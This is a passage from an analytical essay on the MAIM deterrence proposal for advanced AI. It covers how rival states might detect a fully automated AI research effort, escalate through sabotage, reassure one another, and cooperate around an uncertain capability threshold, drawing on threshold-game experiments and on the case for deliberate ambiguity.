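The trigger for an attack is a "destabilizing" AI project. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing research without people.

The rival's intelligence services would have to spot this by watching chips, computing power, data centres and the activities of leading scientists. Later, governments might agree to inspections or to technology that verifies where chips are.

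If the spies conclude that a recursion is under way, their government starts to escalate in steps. It might begin by covertly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The other side has a chance to back down at each step. Ideally, each government foresees the attack and doesn't start a recursion. The proposal favours building data centres far from cities to limit casualties if this deterrence fails.

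The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens a strike before the rival has finished building anything, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds a comparison to the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, and suggests that such a standoff may arise without anyone adopting it as a policy. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

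Both abilities could fade. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over a race, partly because two countries that deter each other both slow down. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

### What a rival could see

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI wants frontier AI development stopped altogether, so it objects to the proposal's method more than its aim. Three of the conditions concern the red line: a rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. MIRI considers the lack of such a line the proposal's main flaw.

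A fully automated laboratory is about the last point at which anyone could still react. Before that, AI takes over research a little at a time, and no single step obviously justifies an attack, a pattern diplomats call salami slicing. Even after reading Anthropic's November 2026 statement about its acceleration threshold and METR's doubts about full automation, a foreign intelligence analyst would still have to decide whether a recursion had begun.

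MIRI also points out that the threat of sabotage is supposed to give a government the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the government can't tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

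Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on spying. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count from outside, but they can mislead in both directions. A government that stockpiles chips for an ordinary national cloud service might look as if it were building a superintelligence, while a better algorithm would not show up in satellite photographs. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they could read about the company in newspapers. Arnold adds that spies close enough to judge a rival's progress are also close enough to steal its methods, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also identifies the difficulty of observing the threshold as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

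High stakes make these errors more dangerous. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival's project is the one it fears. Doing nothing would then cost it *L*, and attacking a harmless project would cost it *C*. Leaving aside the cost of a justified attack, it does better to attack if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If being dominated is 20 times as bad as a mistaken attack, the government should attack once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent, even though it would still think the project was very probably harmless. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to about 9 percent. The rival can make the same calculation and may decide to attack first, which is the spiral Arnold fears.

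Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments will spy on each other and be tempted to sabotage each other in any case. The proposal at least gives them an escalation ladder, a channel for talking and a reason to accept inspections. They also think a recursion would need months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. If it were faster, states could set earlier thresholds with wider safety margins. A rival that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, so the threat might slow it down even if it didn't stop it.

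The first reply is reasonable but incomplete. Poor visibility would be a problem in any race, and a government that expects sabotage can at least prepare for it. But visibility matters more under the proposal than in an ordinary rivalry, because the proposal depends on governments acting on what they see. The timing is a forecast that a government can't check until a recursion has started.

### Reassuring a rival

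The *p* in the calculation above is the rival's estimate, and a government can try to lower it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They accept that AI may never give the United States that ability, but they worry that another country might start a war because it feared that it would.

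To be that afraid, a rival has to believe that AI can deliver such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy or subjugate others. If the rival thought each of these was 50 percent likely given the ones before it (the figures are invented), the combined probability would be 12.5 percent. If American reassurances cut the last figure to 10 percent, the combined probability would fall to 2.5 percent, below the 5 percent at which the government in the earlier example would attack. The reassurances would not make the red line any clearer, but they would give the rival less reason to worry about where it is.

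Patell and Guest suggest measures such as diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems and how. They also discuss steps that would make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult or impossible. Some of these steps depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Promises alone are weak assurances. An American president who publicly renounced domination could break the promise once the country had the advantage, and voters might not punish a betrayal that benefited them. A cost that looks large today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made vastly richer. Leaders and their intentions also change. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be hard to achieve if everyone were certain that America was about to gain overwhelming power, but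 more feasible under realistic uncertainty. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic, arguing that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence.

Restraint also depends on companies. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. A rival state could therefore conclude that a private laboratory had crossed a line, even if the laboratory's own government had not decided anything.

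### Ten players and a hidden threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment on how groups behave when they share a threshold they can't locate. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

Each of the ten players could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

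When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight out of ten groups reached it. In a second version, they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. Then the researchers hid the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and kept the loss at €15. The average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77, and only one group reduced its chance of disaster, to 93 percent. Hiding both the threshold and the size of the loss gave much the same result. The disaster happened in all 20 groups with a hidden threshold.

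The players could still talk. Groups with a hidden threshold proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but 82 percent of the players then gave less than they had pledged.

Arithmetic explains most of this. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Add the €0.05 that every chip pays, and the buyer gets back €0.20 for a €1 chip. The group as a whole gains €2, so everyone wants somebody else to buy it. The narrower the range, the more each chip matters, and buying expensive chips becomes worthwhile when the range is no wider than:

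loss ÷ (price of a chip − buyer's own return) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and 500 students. The second column of the table follows from the rules of the game.

| Threshold | Worth of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
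|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the range at 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Widening the range by five chips at each end was enough for every group to fail. (The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so the second paper appears to reuse those groups and is only partly an independent test.)

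Reducing uncertainty about a threshold helps only if very little uncertainty remains. For *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a similar game over ten rounds. Some groups began with a very uncertain threshold and were given a narrower range halfway through. Cooperation increased when the new range was within 10 percent of the middle value, but not when it was within 30 percent. Even with the 10 percent range, groups did not cooperate reliably enough to prevent disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

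### From poker chips to treaties

The experiments suggest that governments will have trouble cooperating around a capability threshold that nobody can locate. They might agree that a catastrophe is possible, announce an ambitious goal and then each do less than they promised. Nobody knows to within 10 percent where AI becomes dangerous, and most dangers have no scale on which to measure that 10 percent. A shared limit on perplexity would provide a scale but wouldn't show where on it the danger starts.

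The comparison with rival states is limited because the players were mostly students with €31 each, and a laboratory experiment can't put anyone's country at risk. According to the formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made it worthwhile to keep contributing, as long as the others did, in the game with a range of 100 to 200 chips. Leaders who were convinced that crossing a threshold would kill everyone might therefore cooperate despite wide uncertainty about where it lies. If they thought the danger was exaggerated, they might not cooperate even with a fairly precise threshold.

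Other differences make cooperation on AI harder than in the game. No player could gain by pushing the group over the threshold, whereas a country may hope to rule the others by building a superintelligence first. The game is therefore a better model of a shared accident, such as losing control of an AI, than of a contest for dominance. Players also learned exactly how many chips everyone had bought, but countries would have to guess at each other's restraint. Two groups failed even though they knew the threshold, in each case because a single player broke a pledge.

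Real governments have tools that the players lacked. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that don't depend on finding nature's threshold. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The market access rules that IDAIS proposed would work in the same way.

Countries can also choose a line whose position everyone knows, such as the 150-kiloton limit. MIRI suggests drawing it much earlier than a recursion, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors could find these, and a rival could disrupt them. But the line would hold back a great deal of useful AI, and it would have the same blind spots as other limits on compute.

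### The case for deliberate ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". A vague line may even keep a rival further back, since knowing the exact line would encourage it to go right up to it.

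The poker-chip experiments don't refute this, because a country has a much stronger reason to be careful than the players did. A player who bought a chip paid the whole price and got a tenth of the benefit, but a country that provokes sabotage loses its own data centres.

How careful an ambiguous threshold makes a country depends on how much damage the threatened attack would do. Suppose each step of AI progress is worth 1 unit to a country, and it knows only that its rival will attack at some point between step 80 and step 120, with each step equally likely. At step 80, the next step carries a 1 in 40 chance of an attack. If an attack would do 60 units of damage, the expected loss from that step is 1.5 units, which is more than the step is worth, so the country stops. A threshold announced at step 100 would have let it go about 20 steps further. If an attack would do only 10 units of damage,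 the country keeps going until step 110, by which point there is a 75 percent chance that it has provoked an attack. With a threshold announced at step 100, it would have stopped just short and avoided one. Ambiguity therefore deters a country more when the threat is strong, but makes an attack more likely when the threat is weak. MIRI's doubts about sabotage suggest that this threat may be weak.

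Which part of a threat is left vague also matters. The United States doesn't say how it would respond to an invasion of Taiwan, but everybody would recognise an invasion. The cyberattack example is similar, since a national blackout is hard to miss. Barrett and Dannenberg's players coped well when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but failed when they didn't know what would trigger it. MAIM specifies neither the response nor the trigger, and the trigger is a gradual change inside a rival's laboratories.

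Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example. They expect governments to clarify their lines by talking or, if that fails, by launching early, limited attacks that show a rival it has gone too far. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. But an attack can warn a rival only if the rival recognises it as a warning, and engineers who find a corrupted training run may blame a software bug and start again.
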